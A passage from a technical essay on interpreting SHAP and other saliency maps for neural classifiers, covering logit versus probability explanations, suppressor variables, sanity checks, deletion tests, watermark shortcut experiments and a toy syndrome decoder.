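| Output | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for 4 | 2 | 1 |
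| Logit for 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit for 4 minus logit for 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of 4, with two classes | 0 | 0.23 |
| Probability of 4, with a third class | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Pixel A gets twice as much credit as pixel B for the logit of 4, although it doesn't help choose between 4 and 9. In the last row, the third class is another digit whose logit stays at 0. Pixel A now gets some credit because it helps rule that digit out.

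SHAP values are linear in the output they explain, so a user who has the maps for two logits can subtract one from the other to get the map for the difference between the logits, without running the network again.

A map of a single logit can also highlight pixels that have no effect on the network's predictions, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, a copy of a digit classifier could add five times the brightness of a corner pixel to all ten logits. All ten of its logit maps would then give that pixel extra attribution, but its probabilities, probability maps and difference maps would be the same as the original's for every image.

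In real networks too, features important for one class may also be important for others, as Wang and Wang (2022) pointed out in *Why Not Other Classes?*. They proposed subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the chosen class's map, weighting each by its class's share of the probability not assigned to the chosen class. For most gradient-based methods, this gives the same map, apart from its scale, as explaining the chosen class's probability instead of its logit.

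Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments, including one on a network that identifies bird species. They chose images whose second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The logit maps for the two leading species differed mainly in intensity. The probability maps were almost complementary, so regions that counted for one species counted against the other.

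They then kept only the regions that a map marked as favouring the second species and blurred the rest. When only the two leading species were compared, the second had an average probability of 0.288 on the original images, 0.461 with regions from the logit map, and 0.759 with regions from the probability map. These figures are for GradCAM, which scores image regions using gradients in a late layer. Subtracting logit maps works equally well for SHAP, but a SHAP map of a probability isn't exactly a weighted sum of logit maps, because the softmax is nonlinear between the reference and the input.

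*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the difference between explaining logits and explaining probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows, probably because one logit has little effect on a softmax sum with hundreds of terms. But the difference could still be large if two classes out of a thousand share nearly all the probability, because the decision is then effectively between those two.

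Probabilities have their own drawback. They flatten out near 0 and 1, so a pixel can lose about half its credit when another pixel supports the same answer. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and two pixels each add 4. Each pixel gets a log-odds credit of 4. Either pixel alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98, for a credit of 0.48. Together they raise it to 0.9997, so each gets a credit of 0.25.

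*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) found the same dependence when it compared log-odds with probabilities. A feature's SHAP value for log-odds depended only on its own value, mean and coefficient, while its SHAP value for probability also depended on the other features. The disagreement disappeared when the overall variance was low, presumably because the curve from log-odds to probability is nearly straight over a short range.

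The choice of output can also reorder a global bar chart, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* illustrates. Suppose one bit usually raises the log-odds from 4 to 7, and another usually raises them from −0.5 to 0.5. The first gets three times as much credit as the second for the log-odds. For the probability, the first gets 0.017 and the second gets 0.245, because the first mostly acts when the decoder is already almost certain. According to the documentation for SHAP's tree explainer, the "raw" setting explains the log-odds of a two-class model built with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, and the "probability" setting explains its probability. A reader who doesn't know which setting produced a chart can't interpret the lengths of its bars.

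Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, object to drawing a separate map for each class at all. Only the ratios between probabilities matter, they argue, and separate maps ignore this. Their method gives each feature a vector instead of a number. With three classes, the vector has two coordinates, which are the feature's contributions to

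(1/√2) log(p₁/p₂) and √(2/3) log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃)

The first coordinate compares classes 1 and 2, and the second compares both of them with class 3. If the classes are 4, 9 and the third digit, pixel A gets the vector (0, 1.63). This one vector shows that the pixel does nothing to separate 4 from 9 but counts against the third digit. Noé and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency for such vectors. The vectors are harder to read, though, since ten digits require nine coordinates per pixel.

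### An input that only cancels noise

In a naive Bayes classifier, credit for the log-odds measures evidence about the class. The classifier treats the features as independent within each class and adds up one term per feature. For example, if a bit is 1 in 80% of class A and 20% of class B, a 1 adds log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the log-odds of A. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, with two classes and a suitable reference distribution, the classifier's SHAP values equal these terms apart from a fixed shift. A feature unrelated to the class adds log 1, which is 0, so it gets no credit.

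Neural networks give no such guarantee, because they can use one input to correct another. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a physical example of a suppressor variable. One sensor records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat. A second sensor, the suppressor, records only the heartbeat, and the best decoder subtracts this from the first sensor's recording.

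The signal is now the class, with +1 for an imagined left-hand movement and −1 for a right-hand one. The two classes are equally common, and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The table shows one case from each class, both with noise of 3.

| Class | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | SHAP value of sensor 1 | SHAP value of sensor 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
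| −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The −3 correctly describes the network, which subtracts the second reading and depends on doing so for its accuracy. With both sensors working, the network is always right. If sensor 2 gets stuck at 0, the output depends only on the sign of sensor 1, and the network is right only 63% of the time.

Sensor 2 carries no information about the class by itself, but its SHAP value is −3 in both rows. That value is misleading as evidence about the class, because a reader could easily conclude from it that a high reading on sensor 2 points to the right hand.

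Which description matters depends on the user. Haufe and colleagues contrast brain-computer interfacing, which requires accurate decoding, with surgery, which requires deciding where to cut. An engineer maintaining the interface should protect sensor 2. A surgeon who took sensor 2's long bar as a sign that the tissue beneath the sensor controls the hand could remove the wrong tissue.

The conditional rule doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives exact formulas for a two-feature classifier of this kind. For the readings 4 and 3, the conditional formula gives 0.71 to sensor 1 and 0.29 to sensor 2. Sensor 2 is uninformative alone, but once sensor 1 is known, it removes the remaining doubt. The conditional rule credits sensor 2 for this joint information, so its bar changes from negative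 to positive.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can have a completely different meaning in other data. Suppose sensor 2 instead recorded an inverted copy of the brain signal, with its own noise. Subtracting it from sensor 1 would then combine two noisy copies of the signal, so sensor 2 would be informative. If both sensors still averaged zero, the interventional SHAP values for readings of 4 and 3 would remain 4 and −3, so no one could tell from them which situation applied.

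The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, it may be using the attribute to predict performance or to remove the attribute's influence from another input. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method suits such purposes only if a non-zero score always implies a statistical association with the target. That requirement is reasonable for finding informative features, but it would be wrong for the engineer who needs to know about sensor 2.

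A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. In another of the 2013 examples, the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, although only channel 1's average differs between the classes. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the weighted sum. SHAP would rank channel 1 higher, because it multiplies each weight by the reading's distance from its average, and channel 2 varies much less. In a global bar chart, channel 2's bar would be about 40% as long as channel 1's. A suppressor that varied more would have a longer bar.

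For linear decoders, the 2013 paper's remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, the covariance is 1 for sensor 1 and 0 for sensor 2, the suppressor. Researchers still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because the raw weights can highlight sources that only cancel noise.

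The conversion measures how informative a sensor is, but not whether the decoder uses it. A third sensor that recorded the signal perfectly would also have a covariance of 1, even if the decoder gave it a weight of zero. Wilming and colleagues describe a Shapley-based alternative that scores each set of features by the share of the target's variation it explains. For their linear classifier, this method gives the suppressor exactly zero when calculated from the full model.

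Image classifiers can have suppressors too. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translucent watermark that lies over an object and is equally common in every class. A good network might use the visible parts of the watermark to subtract it from the object.

### Averaging maps over many images

Averaging maps over images assumes that each pixel plays a similar role in every image. That is often false for a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image and so can recognise a stroke wherever it appears.

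Averaging maps over many images favours cues that stay in one place. Suppose a stroke gets a credit of 0.8 in every image but is equally likely to appear in any of ten positions. Each position then averages 0.08. If a faint mark in the corner gets 0.2 in every image, the corner is the brightest point on the average map, although the stroke gets four times as much credit in each image. With signed values, a position can also average to zero if ink there supports the class in some images and counts against it in others.

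In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) compared SHAP values for a single decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network on three datasets. For the MNIST handwritten digits, the neural network was convolutional, and they trained each model on 20,000 images and tested it on 5,000 more. They then ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

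| Dataset | Tree accuracy | Boosted trees accuracy | Network accuracy | Top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10 features | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | Same two in all models |
| Handwritten digits, 784 pixels | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 | No agreement |
| Alzheimer's records, 39 features | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | Same first feature in all models |

The models' SHAP attributions agreed where a feature has a fixed meaning. In the Alzheimer's data, the top feature was a clinical rating of dementia, which measures the same thing in every patient, whereas the brightness of pixel 400 has no comparable meaning across digits. SHAP spread the credit almost evenly over the pixels for both the boosted trees and the convolutional network. Because boosted trees test the brightness of particular pixels, a flat average does not reliably indicate that a network detects shapes wherever they appear in the image.

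Lin and Fukuyama also compared whole explanations. Each image has 7,840 SHAP values, one for each pair of pixel and digit. They used UMAP to plot the images in two dimensions, placing images with similar values close together. The boosted trees' explanations formed clusters by digit, separating 8 from 3 and 5, and 7 from 4 and 9. Using the raw pixels had not separated these digits. The convolutional network was the most accurate model, but its explanations formed separate clusters only for 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the other six digits merged.

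Lin and Fukuyama attribute the merging to strokes that fall on different pixels in different images of the same digit. This is plausible, but all three models received the same images, so the variation in stroke position can't be the whole cause. The models may differ because boosted trees have to test fixed pixels, so images of one digit tend to pass the same tests. Lin and Fukuyama also attribute the merging to the additive form of SHAP, but the tree models' SHAP values are additive too.

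Estimation error could also explain the lack of clusters. SHAP values can be computed exactly and efficiently for trees, but the paper describes sampling methods such as KernelSHAP as the way to explain neural networks, and sampling noise in thousands of values could blur the clusters. UMAP can also distort the plot, as the paper warns. The lack of clusters doesn't show that the map for any single image is wrong.

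Average maps are easier to interpret if the images are aligned first. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) does this for face-recognition networks by mapping every face to a standard one, so that the left eye always falls in the same place. Digits have fewer landmarks to align. Syndrome bits have fixed meanings, but similar errors can occur all over a surface code, and if a decoder recognises them anywhere, its average map would probably also be flat.

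### What a highlighted region leaves open

A SHAP map of a single image shows which region gets credit for the output, but not which property of that region the network responded to. For example, three networks could be given the same photograph of a ripe red tomato, where the first responds to red, the second to smooth texture and the third to a round outline. Hiding the region that contains the tomato removes all three properties, so each network's output falls from 1 to 0 and the region gets all the credit in each case. The maps therefore don't show which network responds to colour, but testing the networks on a photograph of a green tomato would separate the first from the other two.

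Finer maps give some evidence of what the network responds to. Credit along the boundary is consistent with a network that responds to edges, and credit across the interior is consistent with one that responds to colour or texture. But a network that responds to any sharp change in brightness, whatever the shape, could also produce credit along the boundary. Separate credit for each colour channel would also help, but the SHAP library's plots combine the channels.

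*Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) compares GradCAM maps from an ordinary network and from one whose training images included versions with the texture suppressed. The second network's maps covered more of each object, including its outline, and the paper takes this as a sign that the network relied more on shape. The training method makes that conclusion plausible, but the wider maps are weak evidence for it. Feathers cover a whole bird, so a texture detector could produce a wide map, and a detector for the shape of a beak would produce a narrow one. Some of the examples were also images that only the second network classified correctly, which may not be typical.

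Heat maps may encourage people to think about parts of an image instead of its general properties. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw the maps more often mentioned features such as legs, tails and bellies when discussing what influenced the network, while those who didn't see them more often mentioned general attributes such as colour and background. The study suggests that maps might lead people to give too little weight to anything that isn't highlighted.

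Some image properties have no particular location for a SHAP map to highlight. If a network relies on the overall lightness of an image, every pixel contributes a little and no region stands out. To measure the attribution to lightness, Clark and colleagues described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation instead of its red, green and blue, which made lightness a separate input. This works for properties of individual pixels, but texture and shape depend on how neighbouring pixels differ, so no choice of colour channels can make them separate inputs.

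## Do SHAP maps pick out the features a network uses?

The evidence is mixed. If absent features take their values from background data, exact SHAP values are zero for any input the network ignores. Estimated values can be nonzero for such inputs, and even exact values can mislead someone about what the network responds to. Some of the best-known tests of heat maps did not include SHAP, so their results apply to it only indirectly.

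### The original evidence

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with two user studies and a test on handwritten digits. In one study, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 for a patient with only one of the symptoms, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1. In the other study, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly, where the profit depended only on the best score. SHAP gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

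The participants already knew how each score worked, so the studies tested whether SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural. They didn't test whether someone could learn an unknown rule from the credit. In the sickness score, for example, curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, although the fever's SHAP value of +1 could suggest that curing it would lower the score.

The digit test comes closer to testing whether the network uses the highlighted pixels. Lundberg and Lee applied each attribution method to a convolutional network on 20 images, using it to choose the 20% of pixels (about 157) whose removal should turn an 8 into a 3. They then removed those pixels and measured the change in the log-odds. Methods that came closer to true SHAP values, including KernelSHAP and a revised version of DeepLIFT, performed better.

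This shows that the chosen pixels affected the network's output, but the test was small and covered only one pair of digits. It compared attribution methods with one another, so it doesn't show how much better they were than choosing inked pixels at random. The methods also explained different quantities, with KernelSHAP and LIME explaining the network's final output and both versions of DeepLIFT explaining a normalised form of the layer before it. SHAP values average the effects of removing pixels, so a test that removes pixels probably favours SHAP, particularly if the test and SHAP replace the removed pixels in the same way.

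### Pixels with no connection to the network

A stricter test uses inputs that cannot affect the output. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits. The neurons communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, and every weight is 0 or 1 (−1, 0 or 1 in some versions). A pixel whose weights to the hidden layer are all 0 has no connection to the rest of the network.

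The researchers counted a pixel as relevant if its SHAP value was further from zero than a fixed threshold. They then checked how many of the relevant pixels had no connection to the hidden layer:

| Sample size | Share of "relevant" pixels with no connection | Mean computation time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46% | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 173.6 seconds |

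The average of the three shares is 47%, the paper's headline figure. Since the share depends so strongly on the sample size, this average is weak evidence about SHAP in general.

Kar and colleagues blame SHAP's treatment of the network as a black box. That can't be the full explanation, because a black-box method can correctly assign zero to pixels that don't affect the network's output. The exact interventional SHAP values of these pixels are zero, and estimating them by switching pixels on in randomly sampled orders also gives exactly zero, even after a single order, because switching on one of these pixels leaves the output unchanged.

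KernelSHAP is different because it fits all the values together. Suppose a network outputs 1 if bits a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A third bit, c, is disconnected. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the reference is all zeros, so the exact values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Suppose also that KernelSHAP samples only a alone and b alone, besides the empty and full coalitions. Both outputs are 0, so the regression gives a and b values of 0. The three values must sum to 1, so c gets a value of 1. This solution fits every sampled output perfectly and passes the sum check, even though c is disconnected. If KernelSHAP also samples the complements of those two coalitions, the regression returns the correct values.

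An error like this could easily arise with 784 pixels. If the sample size in the table is the number of coalitions, the smallest sample had about 13 coalitions per pixel, compared with 64 in Lundberg and Lee's digit test. The falling share of disconnected pixels also suggests that sampling error was at least part of the problem.

The threshold could not have created the errors, because a correct value of zero would fall below any positive threshold, but a low threshold would have let small errors through. With ordinary sampling noise, taking 100 times as many samples cuts the typical error to a tenth. If the threshold had been close to the size of the noise at 10,000 samples, very few disconnected pixels would have passed it at 1,000,000. The share fell only from 57% to 37%, so either the threshold was far below the noise or sampling was not the only cause.

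The value function could also be the cause. The conditional rule can credit a disconnected pixel that is correlated with connected ones, and no amount of sampling would remove that credit. Randomness in the input is another possible cause. Some of the networks received each image as random pulses, with brighter pixels pulsing more often. If the program drew new pulses for every run, the output could change by chance when a disconnected pixel was switched on.

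The paper doesn't report the threshold, the SHAP variant or the background data, so it's impossible to tell the causes apart. Sampling feature orders with fixed pulses and the interventional rule would settle this, because every disconnected pixel should then get an attribution of exactly zero.

The experiment also counts only one kind of error, disconnected pixels that SHAP marked as relevant, and not influential pixels that SHAP missed. Kar and colleagues instead searched for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's output, which can never include a disconnected pixel. For networks that distinguished three digits, these sets averaged 98 to 214 pixels and took three to eight minutes to find with the faster of two solvers. For networks that distinguished all ten digits, they averaged 280 to 437 pixels, and the largest of these averages is more than half the image. A set that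 large still guarantees the output, but it does little to narrow down which parts of the image to examine.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues asked whether attributions reflect what a network has learned. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five starting points.

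The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92 | 79 | 86 |
| Uninformative | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| None | 85 | 87 | 90 |

The networks in the top row clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, because their scores dropped when it stopped predicting the animal.

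The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including GradientSHAP with a black reference, to test images with and without the watermark. They ignored the signs of the attributions and compared the average size in the watermark's area with the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever set the network had been trained on. For GradientSHAP, the presence of the watermark explained 63% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2%.

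Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly follow salience, or how much a feature stands out in the image. Two maps made without a network support this. The presence of the watermark explained 51% of the variation when the map was the image's brightness, and 39% when it came from a simple edge detector.

For GradientSHAP, much of the effect probably comes from the black reference. The method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, so brightening a pixel increases its credit even if the gradient stays the same. With a gradient of 0.5, for example, a pixel of brightness 0.3 gets a credit of 0.15. If a watermark raises its brightness to 0.7, the credit rises to 0.35.

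Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but the all-zero reference was now a white image. GradientSHAP then gave the watermark's area less credit when the watermark was present. The edge detector's response didn't change, so edges alone can't explain GradientSHAP's behaviour.

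A second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for overall lightness. Brightening a test image increased the share of credit that GradientSHAP assigned to lightness, and darkening it reduced that share, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

These results are strong evidence against using an unsigned map to decide whether a feature was informative. They are weaker evidence that GradientSHAP highlights features the network doesn't use, because the watermark affected the outputs of even the networks trained without it. Those networks scored 90 on clean images and 87 when half the images had a watermark, so some attribution to the watermark is correct.

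Ignoring the signs of the attributions may also have hidden a difference between the networks. Suppose a watermark covers four pixels. In a network that uses it as evidence for "dog", each pixel might get +0.2, for a total of +0.8. In a network that has learned nothing useful from it, the pixels might get +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2, for a total of 0. The average absolute value is 0.2 in both cases. Comparing the signed totals would show whether GradientSHAP distinguishes the two kinds of network.

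### Networks with random weights

If a map looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one, it can't explain what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

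"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether the maps from eight methods change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. None of the eight was a version of SHAP. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed.

The results for integrated gradients and for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, are the most relevant to SHAP. In a ReLU network with no bias terms and a black reference, DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives the same values as gradient × input, so DeepSHAP's treatment of ReLUs does too. In both methods' maps of a bird picture, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. The pixel rankings also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept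 the signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Blank pixels can produce this pattern. Suppose 20% of the pixels in a digit image contain ink and the rest are black. If the reference is also black, the blank pixels get a SHAP value of zero for any network. Suppose also that the inked pixels get random scores from two unrelated networks, half positive and half negative. Both maps will look like the digit, and their rank correlation will be about 0.98 if signs are ignored and 0 if they are kept.

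The same would be true of exact SHAP values with a black reference, so a map shaped like a digit is weak evidence that the network has learned about digits. The colours within the strokes are more informative. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could accept maps from a network trained on random labels as legitimate.

Later work showed that the test can mislead. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. The test gives high scores to maps that change when the weights do, and two independent maps of noise are about as different as possible. This favors gradient methods, whose maps are often noisy.

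They also argue that a good map should not change completely. When the test randomises only the upper layers, the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so the pixel should get zero credit both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues point out that Shapley's null player axiom requires this. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer leaves much of the output intact. In one such network, the class scores before and after randomisation were strongly correlated, and a faithful map should reflect that correlation.

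Another problem is that different tests favour different methods. Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured how well each method's map predicted the resulting change in the network's output. Guided backpropagation did much better than integrated gradients on this test, although it had done much worse on the randomisation test.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes. One averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise. This took away some of the gradient methods' advantage and narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, on a similarity scale where identical maps score 1.

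The other repair randomises the entire network and uses entropy to measure how much more complex the map becomes. The score is (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the entropy of the original map's values and ξ(ê) is the entropy after randomisation. A positive score means that the map has become more complex, as expected if it depends on what the network has learned. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best. The score avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel, but it can still depend on the image. With a black reference, the attributions for a digit's blank pixels stay at zero even after randomisation, which limits how complex the map can become.

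Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. For example, one network learned to name a shape and another to name a digit. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this version of the test, though it had failed the original.

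*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every method it compared passed the full randomisation test on a small network with synthetic images. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it highlights the pixels the network uses.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

A more direct test of whether a network uses the pixels SHAP credits most is to delete them and measure how much its performance drops. But deletion can produce images unlike its training data, so the network may fail because the images are unfamiliar rather than because they lack important information.

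ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is designed to avoid this problem. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the test removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on the result. A large drop in accuracy counts as evidence in favour of the map. In that paper, two methods that learn which parts of an image to mask, neither of them SHAP, passed the test, with accuracy falling steeply as more pixels were removed.

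Retraining solves one problem, but the new network can use information that the original ignored. Suppose bits A and B both always equal the correct label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while bit C is random. The original network uses only A. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to A, while conditional SHAP splits it equally between A and B. The table shows the expected accuracy after replacing the highest-ranked bits with 0, with ties broken at random. Lower accuracy counts as a better score for the ranking.

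| Test | Interventional ranking | Conditional ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one bit, keep the network | 50% | 75% |
| Remove one bit, retrain | 100% | 100% |
| Remove two bits, keep the network | 50% | 50% |
| Remove two bits, retrain | 75% | 50% |

The interventional ranking, which correctly identifies the bit the network uses, does better in the test without retraining. The conditional ranking, which finds both bits that carry the answer, does better when the network is retrained, as in ROAR. Deletion without retraining is therefore closer to a test of which features the network uses, while ROAR is closer to a test of which features are informative.

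The shape of the deleted region can also carry information. Suppose a map highlights exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3 and the test replaces them with grey. The image now contains a grey 3, which a retrained network could learn to recognise. Accuracy would stay high, and the map would fail the test despite having highlighted the right pixels.

Redundancy can also mislead the simpler test, which deletes one bit at a time. Suppose a decoder outputs 1 if either of two bits is present, plus 0.4 if a third is present. With all three present and a reference of zeros, the exact SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Deleting one of the first two bits changes nothing, because the other still contributes the full 1. Deleting the third lowers the output by 0.4. The test would make SHAP look wrong, even though the decoder uses all three bits and the SHAP values are correct by definition.

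Clark and colleagues add that deletion tests give higher scores to maps that highlight suppressors, which are inputs that only cancel noise, because removing them also hurts performance. This is appropriate for testing which features a network uses, but it means a high score is poor evidence that the highlighted features are informative.

### Agreement between methods

Different attribution methods often rank the same features differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. With correlations that low, switching methods could easily change the list of top features.

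Disagreement between attribution methods doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Suppose a network's score is the sum of three pixels' brightness values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With a black reference, the pixels' SHAP values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With a white reference, they are −0.8, −0.5 and −0.1. The correlation between the two maps is −1 if signs are ignored, which reverses the ranking of the pixels, and +1 if signs are kept. Both calculations are correct for the same network, so the apparent conflict comes from the choice of reference and the way the maps are compared.

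Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are accurate either. In one of Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on digits, integrated gradients and gradient × input gave the same results, which is unsurprising because their formulas are so similar. DeepSHAP and expected gradients both gave 2/3 and 1/3 for the single neuron whose exact SHAP values are 1/2 each. Agreement is more convincing between methods that make different kinds of error, such as DeepSHAP and a long run of order sampling with the same background data.

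### Finding unknown shortcuts

People often use heat maps to look for unsuspected shortcuts. In a well-known 2019 example, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on a network that distinguished horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class.

Clark and colleagues designed their watermark experiment partly to re-examine this case. LRP again highlighted the watermark when it was a shortcut, but it also did so when the watermark was uninformative or new to the network. GradientSHAP did the same. Treating a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut would therefore have been wrong for two of the three kinds of network.

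SHAP maps can also make a real shortcut less visible. When the brightness scale was reversed, adding the watermark lowered the relative credit that GradientSHAP gave to that area, even for networks that relied on the watermark to recognise dogs. With a black reference, the maps could presumably understate a dark watermark on a pale background in the same way.

The networks' performance was a much clearer sign of which features they used. Breaking the link between watermark and animal lowered the score from 92 to 79, and breaking the link between lightness and class lowered it from 97 to 64. But researchers must already know which feature to change before they can run such a test. A map can still help by suggesting candidates, if the user treats them as guesses to check.

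Clark and colleagues suspect that some successful uses of heat maps looked more convincing than they were because the highlighted features were visually prominent. Brain lesions, for example, often stand out from the surrounding tissue on a scan, so a method that favours prominent structures would highlight them whatever the network had learned. Studies that insert bright artificial lesions to test attribution methods could have the same bias.

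### Estimator, value function or inference

Each misleading result has a different remedy, depending on its cause:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Disconnected pixels get credit | Estimator, with a low threshold letting errors through |
| Brightening an area changes its credit | Value function, because the reference is black |
| A digit's outline survives random weights | Value function, made worse by ignoring signs |
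| A bright watermark looks like a shortcut | Reader's inference from credit to informativeness |
| Removing a high-ranked pixel doesn't hurt a retrained network | Reader's inference from one network to another |

A better calculation reduces only estimator errors. For small decoders, these errors can be measured directly by comparing the estimates with exact values, as was done for the 12-bit quantum decoder. The disconnected pixels can be classed as estimator errors only provisionally, because Kar and colleagues' paper does not specify the value function.

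More computation can't fix a problem with the value function, because exact SHAP values would have the same problem. For the watermark, changing the reference reversed the direction of the effect, so a map made with a single reference could not have shown how much the result depended on the reference.

Readers can draw wrong conclusions from a SHAP value even when it is computed exactly and the reference suits the question. The value reflects how often a feature occurred with each class in training only through the effect this had on the network. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem sets a similar limit on inferring from a feature's SHAP value whether the network uses it.

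## How can a reading of an importance plot be tested?

Each reading of a plot implies a different prediction, so evidence for one reading may not confirm or rule out the others. The tests below all use one 12-bit decoder, invented for illustration. Like the small network in the Steane study, it receives three checks and three flags from each of two rounds and outputs the probability of a logical flip.

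Suppose that only three bits affect the output. One is a flag from round one. The other two record changes in the same check, early (in round one) and late (in round two). The decoder outputs 0.9 if the flag fires and exactly one of the two check bits fires, and 0 otherwise. If both check bits fire, the check has changed and changed back, as it does after a misreading. A spare flag always agrees with the first flag, but the decoder ignores it. The other eight bits have no bearing on the answer. The data contain 10,000 syndromes:

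| Flag | Early check | Late check | Syndromes | Logical flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 400 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

An engineer plots SHAP values for a syndrome in which both flags and the late check fire. The flag and the late check have tall bars, and every other bar is close to zero. The engineer could draw four conclusions from this, each with its own test:

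| Reading | Conclusion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The flag gets the largest share | Compute exact values and vary the background data |
| Use | The output depends on the flag | Flip bits and compare outputs |
| Informativeness | The flag helps to predict logical flips | Measure the relation in the data and retrain without the flag |
| Mechanism | The network combines the flag with the late check | Try inputs where rival rules differ, then change hidden units |

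### Credit: recompute the bars

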